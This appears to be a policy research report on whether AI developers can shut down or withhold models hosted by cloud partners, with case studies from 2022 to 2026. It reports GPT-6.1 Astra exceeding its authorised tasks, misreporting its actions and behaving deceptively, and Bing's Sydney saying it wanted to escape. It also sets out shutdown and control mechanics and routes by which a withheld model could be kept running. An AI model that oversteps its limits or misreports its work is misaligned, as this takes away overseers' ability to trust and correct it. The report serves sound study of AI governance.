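Anthropic operates Claude in Foundry whether it runs on Microsoft's infrastructure or Anthropic's. Customers choose between "Hosted on Azure" and "Hosted on Anthropic" when they set up a model, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Microsoft agrees that Anthropic operates the Azure version, and adds that Anthropic provides the service-level agreement, the promise to customers about reliability. Foundry follows Anthropic's retirement schedule. Anthropic could therefore switch M off in Foundry on its own.

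As of November 2026, only seven of the 18 Claude models in Foundry could run on Azure. Microsoft owns the machines that hold the weights of those seven, and neither Microsoft nor Anthropic explains what would stop Microsoft's staff from copying them. To keep M running against Anthropic's wishes, Microsoft would at least have to take over a service it doesn't operate.

The other 11 models, including every Mythos model and Anthropic's most capable generally available model, Fable 5.2, run only on Anthropic's infrastructure. This probably means machines that Anthropic controls but doesn't necessarily own, since it rents much of its computing power from cloud companies. Microsoft passes its customers' requests to Anthropic, so it doesn't need a copy of those models.

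### OpenAI's models on Azure

In its 2025 documentation, Microsoft told customers that it hosted OpenAI's models in its own Azure environment and that the service did not interact with any service OpenAI operated. This is consistent with Microsoft's October 2025 terms with OpenAI, under which Microsoft kept its rights to weights and inference code. OpenAI could not itself have switched off a model that Microsoft ran this way.

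The exceptions are the models in Copilot that OpenAI runs itself. OpenAI could cut those off, but Microsoft could move Copilot to its own copy of the same model if it had one. The published descriptions don't cover who holds the encryption keys for Microsoft's copies.

| Service | Who operates the model | Where the weights are | Who could stop the service alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models on Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's machines | Microsoft |
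| OpenAI-operated models in Copilot | OpenAI | Machines OpenAI controls | OpenAI or Microsoft |
| OpenAI's models in Bedrock | Presumably Amazon | Presumably Amazon's machines | Presumably Amazon |
| Claude in Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's machines | Amazon |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Mostly Amazon's machines | Anthropic or Amazon |
| Claude on Google Cloud, Google managed | Google | Google's machines | Google |
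| Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic managed | Anthropic | Google's machines | Anthropic or Google |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Azure | Anthropic | Microsoft's machines | Anthropic or Microsoft |
| Claude in Foundry, hosted on Anthropic | Anthropic | Machines Anthropic controls | Anthropic or Microsoft |

### An order to switch off at noon

Suppose Anthropic has released M through all these services and supplied it to a government that runs it on an isolated network. Anthropic then decides that M is too dangerous and orders it switched off everywhere.

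| Step | Servers Anthropic runs | Servers a host runs | Isolated government network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse new requests | Anthropic alone | The host | The government or its contractor |
| Shut down the servers running M | Anthropic alone | The host, in every region | The government or its contractor |
| Take M out of the cloud company's catalogue | The cloud company | The host | The government or its contractor |
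| Switch off versions that customers have fine-tuned | Anthropic alone | The host | The government or its contractor |
| Delete the copy of the weights | Anthropic alone | The host | The government or its contractor |
| Check that M is off | Anthropic alone | The host; Anthropic can only send test requests | The government or its contractor |
| Refuse to supply a newer model | Anthropic alone | Anthropic alone | Anthropic alone |

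Anthropic could probably stop M on its own servers within minutes. The catalogue entry would remain until the cloud company removed it, but customers who chose M would get an error. If the host runs the gateway and the servers, it could stop M almost as fast, provided it was willing. If it refused, Anthropic could only withhold newer models, which wouldn't affect M.

The order of the shutdowns would matter too. Anthropic tells customers that they can use both Bedrock and Claude Platform on AWS and "fail over between them", meaning their software can switch to one when the other stops working. If Anthropic shut M down on its own servers at 12:05 and Amazon took until evening, some of those customers' software would move to Bedrock automatically. Much of the use of M would continue there, where Anthropic could no longer monitor it. Anthropic could instead wait until Amazon was ready and stop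 both at once, but M would stay on everywhere until then.

### Sworn statements about the military's copies

The best evidence about isolated copies comes from a lawsuit in which Anthropic wanted to show how little control it had. The Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, had insisted on using Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued after President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude on February 27, 2026, and War Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the same day that the company was a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems.

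Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the department's justification. In his memo of March 2, quoted in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), he warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a sworn declaration on March 17, he called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

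Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, swore that the company "does not have the access required to disable the technology", according to *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). The court order gives his more detailed technical account, in which Anthropic's part in a deployment ends when it provides the model to the department or a contractor. The model then stays as it is, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it or see what users type. Anthropic can't update it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving.

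Anthropic's other safeguards would not help it stop the model either. The military version has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its contractual ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

Anthropic made the same argument in a second case, in which its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) challenged a separate supply chain designation under another law. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company told the appeals court it had no visibility, technical ability or "kill switch" once the Pentagon had deployed a model.

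At a hearing in March, the government's lawyer no longer disputed that Anthropic couldn't alter a deployed model and argued instead that the company might manipulate future updates, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. Michael's next declaration, on March 24, covered only the risk from updates. The government later described that risk as Anthropic supplying a "poisoned" model. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and wrote that the company "undisputedly lacks" backdoor access to deployed models.

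Anthropic had an interest in denying that it could switch Claude off, because the government's original case depended on that ability. But Ramasamy made his statement under oath, and the department had access to the systems and a strong reason to contradict him. That it dropped the claim instead is strong evidence that he was right. By then neither side disputed the point, so the judge didn't need to test the systems. Ramasamy's statement covers only national security systems, so it doesn't establish what Anthropic can do in a commercial service, where the companies' documentation is better evidence.

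The lack of access that helped Anthropic in court would be a serious problem in a pause. If the department had a copy of M and M turned out to be dangerous, Anthropic could explain the danger, ask the department to stop using it, and refuse to supply a successor. But M would not wear out, so the department could keep using it for as long as it found the model useful.

The department's plans for removing Claude suggest that even a willing operator might be slow. After Trump's order, the General Services Administration, which buys technology for federal agencies, announced that it would immediately suspend all Anthropic models on a shared government platform, but the military's chief information officer gave the department's offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems. The department might move faster in an emergency, since it was replacing a supplier rather than responding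 to a dangerous model, but it would still have to find every system that used Claude.

### Ways for a developer to keep control

A developer keeps the most control if it never gives partners the weights. Anthropic seems to do this with the 11 models in Foundry that run only on its own infrastructure, although it doesn't give safety as the reason and may just have added the most popular models to Azure first. Withholding the weights protects a model only if the developer does it with every partner. For example, keeping Mythos off Azure doesn't affect the copies that Google runs.

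A developer can also put the weights on a partner's hardware but operate the servers itself, as Anthropic does on all three clouds. Anthropic can then shut the model off on its own, but it still has to trust the hardware's owner not to copy the weights or take over the machines. This arrangement also limits sales, because some customers insist that the cloud company run everything.

Encryption could let a host operate the servers while the developer kept the power to stop them. The developer would encrypt M before delivering it and keep the key on its own systems. Each of the host's servers would have to prove that it was running approved software before it received the key, and would need regular permission to continue. If Anthropic refused to renew that permission, the servers would stop when the current permission expired, perhaps an hour later. Chipmakers already sell processors designed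 to keep data encrypted while they work on it and to prove what software they are running. But neither the developers nor the cloud providers describe using such a system to control the weights of Claude or OpenAI's models on these services.

The developer's control over the key would also be the main objection to such a system. A fault in Anthropic's key system could take M down for every Bedrock customer, and Amazon would have to explain an outage it couldn't fix. A military customer would be even less likely to accept the system, since a key Anthropic could withhold during an operation is very close to the kill switch Michael accused it of having.

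## What partners did when a model was held back or withdrawn

In 2022, Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public in India, before OpenAI had released it and reportedly without a safety approval that both companies had agreed to require. This is the closest known case of a partner undoing a developer's decision to hold a model back. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted models in 2026, and no partner is known to have defied them, but the partners had little reason to resist those restrictions.

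### The joint Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a joint Deployment Safety Board that could approve or block releases by either company. Microsoft said in a 2023 statement on its safety policies that the two had established the board's processes in 2021. Any model above agreed capability thresholds needed a review before its first release or "downstream deployment", which presumably means use in a product built on the model. In an update for the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, OpenAI wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold".

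The words "either party" matter for a pause because the published licence terms contain nothing that clearly stops Microsoft from deploying a dangerous model that falls short of AGI. The safety board could have stopped such a deployment if its approval required the agreement of OpenAI's side. OpenAI says the board dealt only with deployment, so it would not have helped with a decision to stop training. The companies' October 2025 and April 2026 announcements don't mention the board, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still needs its approval for anything.

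OpenAI says GPT-4 was the first model that qualified for the board's review. If the accounts of the India test are right, Microsoft bypassed the board on that model.

### GPT-4 in India, 2022

Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarises an April 2026 investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz in The New Yorker. It says Microsoft tested GPT-4 through Bing in India in 2022 without clearance from the safety board and without telling users which model they were using. OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March 2023.

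*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, also says that Microsoft ran the test without approval and that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors. According to Madhyamam, one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about the test informally after a board meeting where Altman had not mentioned it.

Microsoft's account changed. In February 2023, a spokesperson told Semafor that the company had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020. That may well be true, but it omits the 2022 GPT-4 test. Another spokesman, Frank Shaw, told The New York Times that the India tests had not involved GPT-4, but Microsoft has since confirmed that they did.

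This confirmation is the best evidence in the case, because Microsoft had denied the claim and had nothing to gain by reversing itself. But it covers only the use of GPT-4, and the claim that Microsoft lacked approval comes from insiders. Hagey and The New Yorker's reporters may have spoken to some of the same people, so their accounts are not necessarily independent.

It is less clear whether OpenAI objected. Madhyamam says OpenAI "had reportedly advised against the test", which would mean a partner overruled a developer. But the same article says OpenAI's leadership did not know about the test at the time. Both could be true if OpenAI staff objected without telling their superiors, or if "leadership" means only the directors. In either case, OpenAI as a company may never have taken a position. Microsoft would then have seriously breached a safety process by going ahead without the required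 approval, but it would not have overruled a company decision.

The small trial exposed members of the public to a model that the board had not cleared, so Microsoft could have made only a weak argument that the trial was neither a release nor a deployment.

The test also indicates that Microsoft had a working version of GPT-4 in 2022, months before the public did, either as its own copy or through OpenAI's servers. OpenAI therefore supplied at least one unreleased model under the contract then in force. The companies have rewritten the contract three times since, so this is only modest evidence about whether Microsoft gets OpenAI's models before their release today.

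There is no public record of any consequence for Microsoft. Madhyamam quotes the researcher Jacob Hilton as saying the incident was "kind of completely ignored". OpenAI's directors had the clearest duty to object, but they could hardly do so while they didn't know about it. They also seem to have been poorly informed about the safety board in general. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* says Altman told them in winter 2022 that the board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and that the director Helen Toner later learned it had approved only one. A developer can't enforce a pause against a partner if the people in charge of the pause don't know what the partner is doing.

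### Bing's chatbot, February 2023

A few months later, Microsoft launched a chatbot in Bing that ran on an early version of GPT-4, about five weeks before OpenAI released the model. OpenAI had reportedly warned Microsoft beforehand.

After its launch, the chatbot told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape the search engine, and that it loved him. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft and OpenAI then "raced to reassure the public". At the time, Microsoft was offering the chatbot only to a limited set of users.

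Even if the report that OpenAI warned Microsoft is accurate, Microsoft probably did not defy OpenAI by launching. OpenAI may have raised concerns but accepted Microsoft's decision, and it would have been unlikely to help defend a launch it had tried to forbid. The safety board may also have approved the launch. Microsoft said in 2023 that GPT-4 had gone through the joint review, though it could have been referring to OpenAI's own release in March.

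More worryingly, Microsoft had learned little from its earlier tests. A Microsoft executive wrote on Twitter that Sydney had been "running in several markets for a year with no one complaining". But early testers had complained, as Semafor reports, and he later acknowledged that his team had apparently missed some cases. A partner that runs a model is often the first to receive complaints about it. If the partner overlooks those complaints or doesn't pass them on, the developer may not realise that the model needs to be withdrawn.

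### Military use through Azure, 2023

Developers also hold models back from particular uses. Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies included a blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses of its models. In March 2026, Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service in 2023, while the ban was in force. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* reports that a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed the service became available to the US government in 2023 and said it was subject to Microsoft's terms of service, but did not say when the Pentagon gained access.

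OpenAI had released these models, so Microsoft was not serving a withheld one. OpenAI may also have agreed that Microsoft's terms would apply to Microsoft's customers, in which case nobody broke a rule. Gizmodo's account does not mention any complaint from OpenAI.

But the episode shows how a developer's restriction can fail to reach a partner's customers. Suppose OpenAI released the imaginary model M and then banned its use for biology on safety grounds. If Microsoft sold M under its own terms, the ban might bind only customers who bought M from OpenAI. To cover Microsoft's customers, OpenAI would need a contract that made Microsoft adopt the same ban, or some technical control over Microsoft's service.

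### Claude Mythos Preview and the June 2026 shutdown

In 2026, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected users, some of whom could reach it through a cloud company.

How well Anthropic can enforce such a limit depends on who runs the servers. It runs the Mythos models itself in Foundry, but in the Google-managed service it has to trust Google to keep to the limit. Outsiders can't readily check whether Google did, because a customer who got in without approval would have had no reason to say so. But Google had little reason to let extra customers in, since a few more sales would have earned it small fees and could have led Anthropic to deny it early access to the next restricted model.

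In June, the US Commerce Department restricted exports of two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all its customers. This is the shutdown Karstens described.

The government's order covered only foreigners, and Anthropic extended the shutdown to Americans. A cloud company that could reliably identify its American customers might have kept serving them legally, but against Anthropic's decision. If Amazon and Google switched the models off for Americans too, they did slightly more than the order required. But they probably had the same trouble as Anthropic identifying customers' nationalities, and faced legal penalties for mistakes. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence of what they would do if Anthropic withdrew a model on its own initiative.

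It is not clear how long each cloud took to switch the models off or when each one restored them. Even though the government was involved, the shutdown times would show how fast a host can act when it has strong reason to hurry. If a host took several hours under a government order, it would probably take longer after a request from Anthropic alone. By November, Google and Microsoft were both offering Mythos models to approved customers.

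Microsoft had been less obliging towards the government in March, after Hegseth called Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Gizmodo, it was the first major company to say it would keep offering Anthropic's products to its clients. In that case, both Microsoft and Anthropic wanted the models to stay on sale. Still, Microsoft was evidently willing to annoy a powerful customer to keep a model available. That is some reason to think it might also annoy a developer, although the developer would have more ways to retaliate over future models.

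### GPT-6 Astra's limited release

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, at first only for a restricted group of organisations. Microsoft's limited programme began the same day, and Sweetman and Moneypenny said availability would expand to participating customers. Asianet Newsable reports that Nadella soon posted about "early customers already using Astra on Azure".

The limit kept out at least one person, Vesa Nopanen, who writes about Microsoft's workplace software. He looked for Astra in his Foundry account as soon as Microsoft announced it and couldn't get access (Nopanen, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra in Microsoft Foundry*). One blogger's experience is limited evidence, but it is independent of both companies' announcements.

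By September 22, Microsoft was promoting Astra for everyday business use alongside two other models, Sol and Luna (Moneypenny, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra, Sol, and Luna for production AI agents in Microsoft Foundry*). The limited stage had therefore lasted less than three weeks, or had at least become much less restrictive. OpenAI had intended from the start to widen access through its API and paid ChatGPT plans.

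Microsoft's restraint in those weeks is only mildly reassuring, because Microsoft and OpenAI were both preparing to sell Astra widely and neither had to give up more than a few days of sales. It would have been more informative if OpenAI had kept Astra restricted for six months while Microsoft's customers demanded it.

Microsoft may have had a copy of Astra before OpenAI launched it, because Microsoft's customers were using the model on launch day. If Microsoft was running Astra itself, as it does with most OpenAI models on Azure, it must have received a copy early in order to prepare. But OpenAI may instead have run Astra for Microsoft's first customers, as it does for some models in Copilot.

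### The training pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026 and again in September. The later pause covered its most capable systems, and OpenAI resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The article, published on November 17, described the restart as recent.

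Neither pause left Microsoft with a new finished model to serve, so it could have undone them only by continuing OpenAI's training itself. There is no sign that it tried. Microsoft kept selling the OpenAI models it already had and developing its own models, and nothing in the published terms suggests that OpenAI's pauses should have stopped it from doing either.

On September 28, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks and on telling users what work it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved deceptively more often than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose its actions. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra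 Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that it had improved in other respects, such as giving up less often on hard tasks. But it tried to use external tools when that could create safety risks.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of a pause as this report uses the term. OpenAI had built the model for release, found it unsafe and chose to withhold it without a government order. It shelved the model at most five weeks before the planned launch, so if Microsoft receives models early enough to offer them on launch day, it might already have had Astra or been about to get it.

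There seems to be no public sign that Microsoft had the model, used it, asked for it or said it had no access. Rai, NDTV Profit and Bloomberg don't mention Microsoft, and they describe the decision as OpenAI's alone. Rai names ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool Codex as the products that were due to get the model.

Microsoft would have had little reason to want GPT-6.1 Astra, because the faults that made it unsafe also made it a poor product. A company that uses an AI agent to handle its invoices doesn't want one that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did. A model withheld because it was too good at breaking into computers would be a harder case. It might still be an excellent office assistant, and Microsoft might believe its own filters could deal with the danger.

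Microsoft also had only a short wait, because OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after shelving its predecessor. Microsoft would have needed much of that time to prepare the unfinished predecessor for sale, and would have risked a public fight with OpenAI over a model that would soon be out of date.

### How much the lack of known defiance is worth

None of these cases clearly shows a partner serving a model while its developer was still refusing to allow it. Microsoft came closest in India, but that case would count only if someone with authority at OpenAI had refused.

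| Case | Had the developer refused? | Could the partner run the model? | Did it do so anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India, 2022 | Approval was reportedly missing; staff may have objected | Yes | Yes |
| Bing's chatbot, 2023 | OpenAI reportedly gave a warning; no known refusal | Yes | Yes, perhaps with approval |
| Military use through Azure, 2023 | OpenAI's own policy banned it; unclear whether the ban covered Azure | Yes | Reportedly |
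| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Yes, for customers it had not selected | Google could; Microsoft probably could not | No known case |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Yes, after a government order | Probably, where the cloud company ran the servers | No known case |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, for customers outside the limited release | Probably | No known case |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, from September 2026 | Yes | Unknown | No known case |

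Partners may have become more careful since 2023, because the models are more dangerous and regulators pay more attention. But the known cases are weak evidence of this, since reporters have had years to investigate the older ones and much less time to look for recent ones. Wired's report on the Pentagon came about three years after the events. The India test stayed hidden even in February 2023, when journalists were asking Microsoft about its chatbot trials in India. If Microsoft had run GPT-6.1 Astra internally in October 2026, the public would probably not know by December.

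A lack of reports is stronger evidence against a breach that was likely to become public. Suppose someone initially sees a 20 percent chance that Microsoft openly sold GPT-6.1 Astra to customers. Thousands of people would have seen it, so perhaps only 2 percent of such breaches would stay secret for two months. After two months with no reports, the chance falls to about half a percent. If the same person sees a 20 percent chance of a small internal trial, which might stay secret 90 percent of the time, the same lack of reports lowers that chance only to about 18 percent. The starting figures are invented, but the gap between the results would remain under any reasonable assumptions.

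We can therefore safely conclude that Microsoft didn't put GPT-6.1 Astra on general sale. Silence is much weaker evidence about whether Microsoft's engineers had a copy, tested it, or used its answers to train something else. It also can't show whether Microsoft asked for the model and OpenAI refused, because both companies would have had good reason to keep such a dispute private.

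## Whether a partner could develop a withheld model further

Microsoft could almost certainly train an OpenAI model further if it had the weights, because it now builds large models itself. The published terms probably allow small changes, but they may limit a large successor built with OpenAI's methods. If only OpenAI paused, Microsoft would rarely gain much from developing the model further, because a leading model usually loses its lead within weeks. It could gain far more if every other developer had paused too.

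Further development is also harder to undo than serving. Microsoft could stop serving the imaginary model M by shutting down the servers, but another model it had trained on M's answers would keep some of M's abilities. Copies of that model might also leave Microsoft, which announced in November 2026 that it would license the weights of its own models to selected customers, according to Exame's *Microsoft lança IA própria para programar e disputa preço com OpenAI* (2026).

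### Four ways to build on M

Fine-tuning would be the easiest way to develop a withheld model further. Microsoft very likely has permission to fine-tune the models it receives from OpenAI, because its right to OpenAI's fine-tuning code would otherwise be of little use. It also has experience fine-tuning other companies' models. Its MAI-DS-R1 was a fine-tuned version of R1, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, according to *Microsoft strikes out on its own*.

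Fine-tuning M would take a trivial amount of computing power for a company of Microsoft's size. MAI-Thinking-1, which Microsoft announced in June 2026, uses 34.7 billion of its weights at a time and was trained on 33.55 trillion tokens (fragments of text), according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026). By a common rule of thumb of six calculations per active weight per token, that training took about 7 × 10²⁴ calculations. The roughly 8,000 Nvidia chips Microsoft used could do this in two or three weeks at typical efficiency. The same chips could fine-tune a model of that size on a billion tokens in about a minute. M would probably be larger, but fine-tuning it would still take little computing power.

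Reinforcement learning would take more work. The model attempts a task many times, software grades the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make the successful approaches more likely. Microsoft would need M's weights, a large supply of tasks that software can grade, and enough chips to generate the attempts. It already has the tasks and chips, because it trained MAI-Thinking-1 this way. Its engineers would have to adapt their training software to M, but they could use their own methods instead of OpenAI's. This training would be especially worrying if OpenAI had withheld M for being too capable, since it could make M better at long and difficult tasks.

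To distil M into a model of its own, Microsoft would need only enough of M's answers. It has done this too, building its Phi models by distilling GPT-4 and GPT-5. With the weights, it could also train its model to match the probability M gives to each possible next token, which provides more information than the finished answer does. That works best when both models divide text into the same tokens, and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 already uses an OpenAI tokenizer. The October terms don't mention distillation, but they allow Microsoft to use OpenAI's IP to develop AGI, which suggests that distilling M would be permitted.

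To train a successor from scratch, Microsoft would want OpenAI's development methods, which fall under research IP, where its rights are shorter and less certain. Those rights may be of little use without OpenAI's cooperation. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, struggled to replicate OpenAI's models and complained for weeks that OpenAI wasn't meeting its contractual obligations, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information. OpenAI shared information so selectively that Microsoft's teams had trouble understanding "chain of thought" reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI would presumably share even less during a pause.

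Amazon and Google are also capable of developing a withheld model further, but no published terms give either company the right to alter Claude's weights or use Anthropic's training methods.

### The compute thresholds

Before October 2025, Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025). The Wall Street Journal's sources said the ban was to last until 2030. Goldman and Kahn (2025) report in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’* that Microsoft's contract with OpenAI also capped the size of the models it could train. Suleyman told them this was "a big limitation" for a company of Microsoft's scale.

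The October terms freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, and nine days later Suleyman announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. The new compute thresholds apply only if Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI before OpenAI declares AGI. OpenAI put these thresholds well above the largest systems of the time.

OpenAI didn't publish the thresholds or explain what happens when a model reaches one. Microsoft might have to stop, or it might only have to notify OpenAI or negotiate new terms. It is also unclear whether the thresholds measure the calculations in a training run or the chips that perform them. Press accounts of the older cap don't help much. Goldman and Kahn describe it as a limit in FLOPS, which they define as calculations per second, but they also call it an approximation of the cumulative total.

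The thresholds may not apply if Microsoft starts from a finished model. Suppose OpenAI used 10²⁷ calculations to train M, and Microsoft fine-tuned it with another 10²¹. If the thresholds count only Microsoft's own training, the modified M would be far below them. If they also count OpenAI's training, M might exceed them before Microsoft fine-tuned it. Microsoft could also argue that it was adapting M for office work, not developing AGI.

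Microsoft's April 2026 post leaves it unclear whether the thresholds still apply. Willison's reading of the amendment implies that the companies dropped the process for declaring AGI. If they did, the thresholds would no longer have an end point and might last as long as the licence. But the companies may have dropped the thresholds too, which would leave Microsoft free to train models of any size with OpenAI's technology.

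There is no public sign that the October thresholds have ever stopped Microsoft from doing anything. Microsoft describes MAI-Thinking-1 as medium-sized, so it was probably well below the thresholds. If Microsoft built it without OpenAI's IP, they didn't apply at all. The older cap did hold Microsoft back, but it limited harmless models as well as dangerous ones, and its most obvious purpose was to protect OpenAI from a competitor.

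The thresholds could matter more as models grow. If the companies set them at ten times the largest systems of 2025, and leading training runs grew fourfold each year, those runs would reach the thresholds around the middle of 2027. The thresholds might then prevent Microsoft from training a much larger successor while OpenAI was pausing. They probably still would not stop Microsoft from fine-tuning M or distilling it into a smaller model, which are the easiest ways to build on a withheld model.

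### What Microsoft can build on its own

Microsoft started well behind the leading developers. It trained MAI-1-preview on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but the model ranked about 13th for text on the public leaderboard LMArena when testing began in August 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Unveils First In-House MAI Models*.

MAI-Thinking-1 was a clear improvement, though it is hard to tell how large. In a blind comparison across 1,276 tasks, professional raters preferred it to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (2026). Microsoft also claimed the model matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering. But The Decoder's *Copilot goes cheap as Microsoft phases out OpenAI and Anthropic models* concludes from Microsoft's published benchmarks that the model was well behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's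 and roughly level with DeepSeek V3.2. The Decoder is independent of Microsoft, but it relied on Microsoft's results and did not test the model itself. Suleyman was more modest than some of the marketing, saying in Semafor's *Microsoft’s AI chief on the greatest game of catchup ever played* that Microsoft was level with "what was state of the art just a few months ago".

Microsoft says it trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation from other companies' models, and Suleyman told Semafor that he refuses to allow it. Microsoft's stated reason is that a model trained to imitate another remains tied to that model's design choices. If Microsoft keeps to this policy, it won't distil M. However, it could drop the policy at any time, and the Phi models show that it used to have no objection to distillation.

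The statement is also narrower than it sounds, as Bouchard argues in *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* Microsoft still used self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs or those of a related model. A company can also learn from a partner's code and methods without using distillation, so the statement doesn't establish that MAI-Thinking-1 was developed without benefiting from OpenAI's work.

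Microsoft has since shown that it can improve its models quickly. Two months after announcing a small coding model, it released an update that performed 22 percent better on programming tasks in one of Microsoft's own tools, according to TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI-Code-1.1-Flash*. IlSoftware.it's *MAI Code 2 e Flash* reports that in November the larger MAI Code 2 averaged 63.2 percent on a set of coding tests, compared with 64.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and 65.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Microsoft also claimed in *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) that its MAI Cyber 2 Flash beat GPT-6 Astra on a cybersecurity benchmark at less than 2 percent of the cost.

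These are Microsoft's own figures, and Exame notes that the company ran three of the four coding tests on its internal platform. Microsoft acknowledges that it tuned MAI Code 2 for common business programming, not for scientific research or very long autonomous tasks. The results are good evidence that Microsoft could take a finished model as capable overall as Astra and train it for a particular job. They don't show that it could build such a model itself, which is much harder.

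### How quickly a frozen model loses its value

A withheld model stays the same while its competitors improve. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Record-setting models have led the index for a median of about seven weeks. The best score rises by about 15 points a year, or about two points every seven weeks.

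Suppose M matches the best available model when OpenAI withholds it, and Microsoft could improve M by 5 points a year. The 5-point rate is invented, but a partner working on someone else's model would probably progress more slowly than the whole industry.

| Time since OpenAI withheld M | Others continue, M unchanged | Others continue, Microsoft improves M | All others pause, Microsoft improves M |
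|---|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 2 points behind | 1.3 points behind | 0.7 points ahead |
| Six months | 7.5 points behind | 5 points behind | 2.5 points ahead |
| One year | 15 points behind | 10 points behind | 5 points ahead |

If OpenAI pauses alone, M falls behind whether or not Microsoft works on it. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this pattern, since OpenAI released a successor 50 days later. If M began 5 points ahead of every other model, it would take about four months to lose its lead. It might take longer, because the frontier could rise by less than 15 points a year without OpenAI, which has set some of the records.

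The index measures general ability, so it could understate the value of a model with one unusual skill. If OpenAI withheld M because it was exceptionally good at breaking into computers, M might remain the best at that for a year after other models overtook it on everything else. It could also remain just as dangerous after it stopped being the best. But Microsoft would have little commercial reason to fight over a model when customers could buy a better one elsewhere.

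If every other developer paused, M would keep its value throughout the pause, and Microsoft could take the lead by improving M even slowly. Microsoft's rights to M therefore matter most in the kind of pause that many people consider most worthwhile, where no developer has to fear that a rival will get ahead.

Microsoft is a developer itself, so a serious agreement among all developers would presumably include it. But the agreement would have to cover more than large training runs. If it banned only runs above a certain size, Microsoft could keep fine-tuning M, and perhaps continue reinforcement learning on it, without breaking the agreement.

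### What Microsoft would gain and lose

Microsoft's products still depend heavily on other companies' models. In July 2026, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models handled most of Copilot's traffic, according to Stan (2026), in *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps*. Microsoft's own models had taken over tens of thousands of prompts in programs such as Excel and Outlook, but Copilot processes many millions each week, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*. If OpenAI withdrew a model that much of Copilot relied on, Microsoft would have a strong reason to keep serving it, but less reason to spend months improving it.

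Microsoft might also develop M to make it safer. If OpenAI had withheld M for exceeding its instructions, Microsoft's engineers could try to remove the fault through training and then argue that the pause was no longer necessary. Microsoft AI treats unnecessary refusals as defects alongside unsafe answers, so the two companies could disagree in good faith about when M was ready. But training can teach a model to hide a fault, and OpenAI's engineers, who built M, would be better placed to notice.

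A pause of a few months may delay some of OpenAI's payments to Microsoft without reducing the total, because the payments are capped. Sweezy puts the cap on OpenAI's 20 percent revenue share at $38 billion, which OpenAI would reach after earning $190 billion. Sweezy also reports an estimate that the cap will save OpenAI $97 billion at its growth rate at the time, which implies that OpenAI would reach the cap well before the payments end in 2030.

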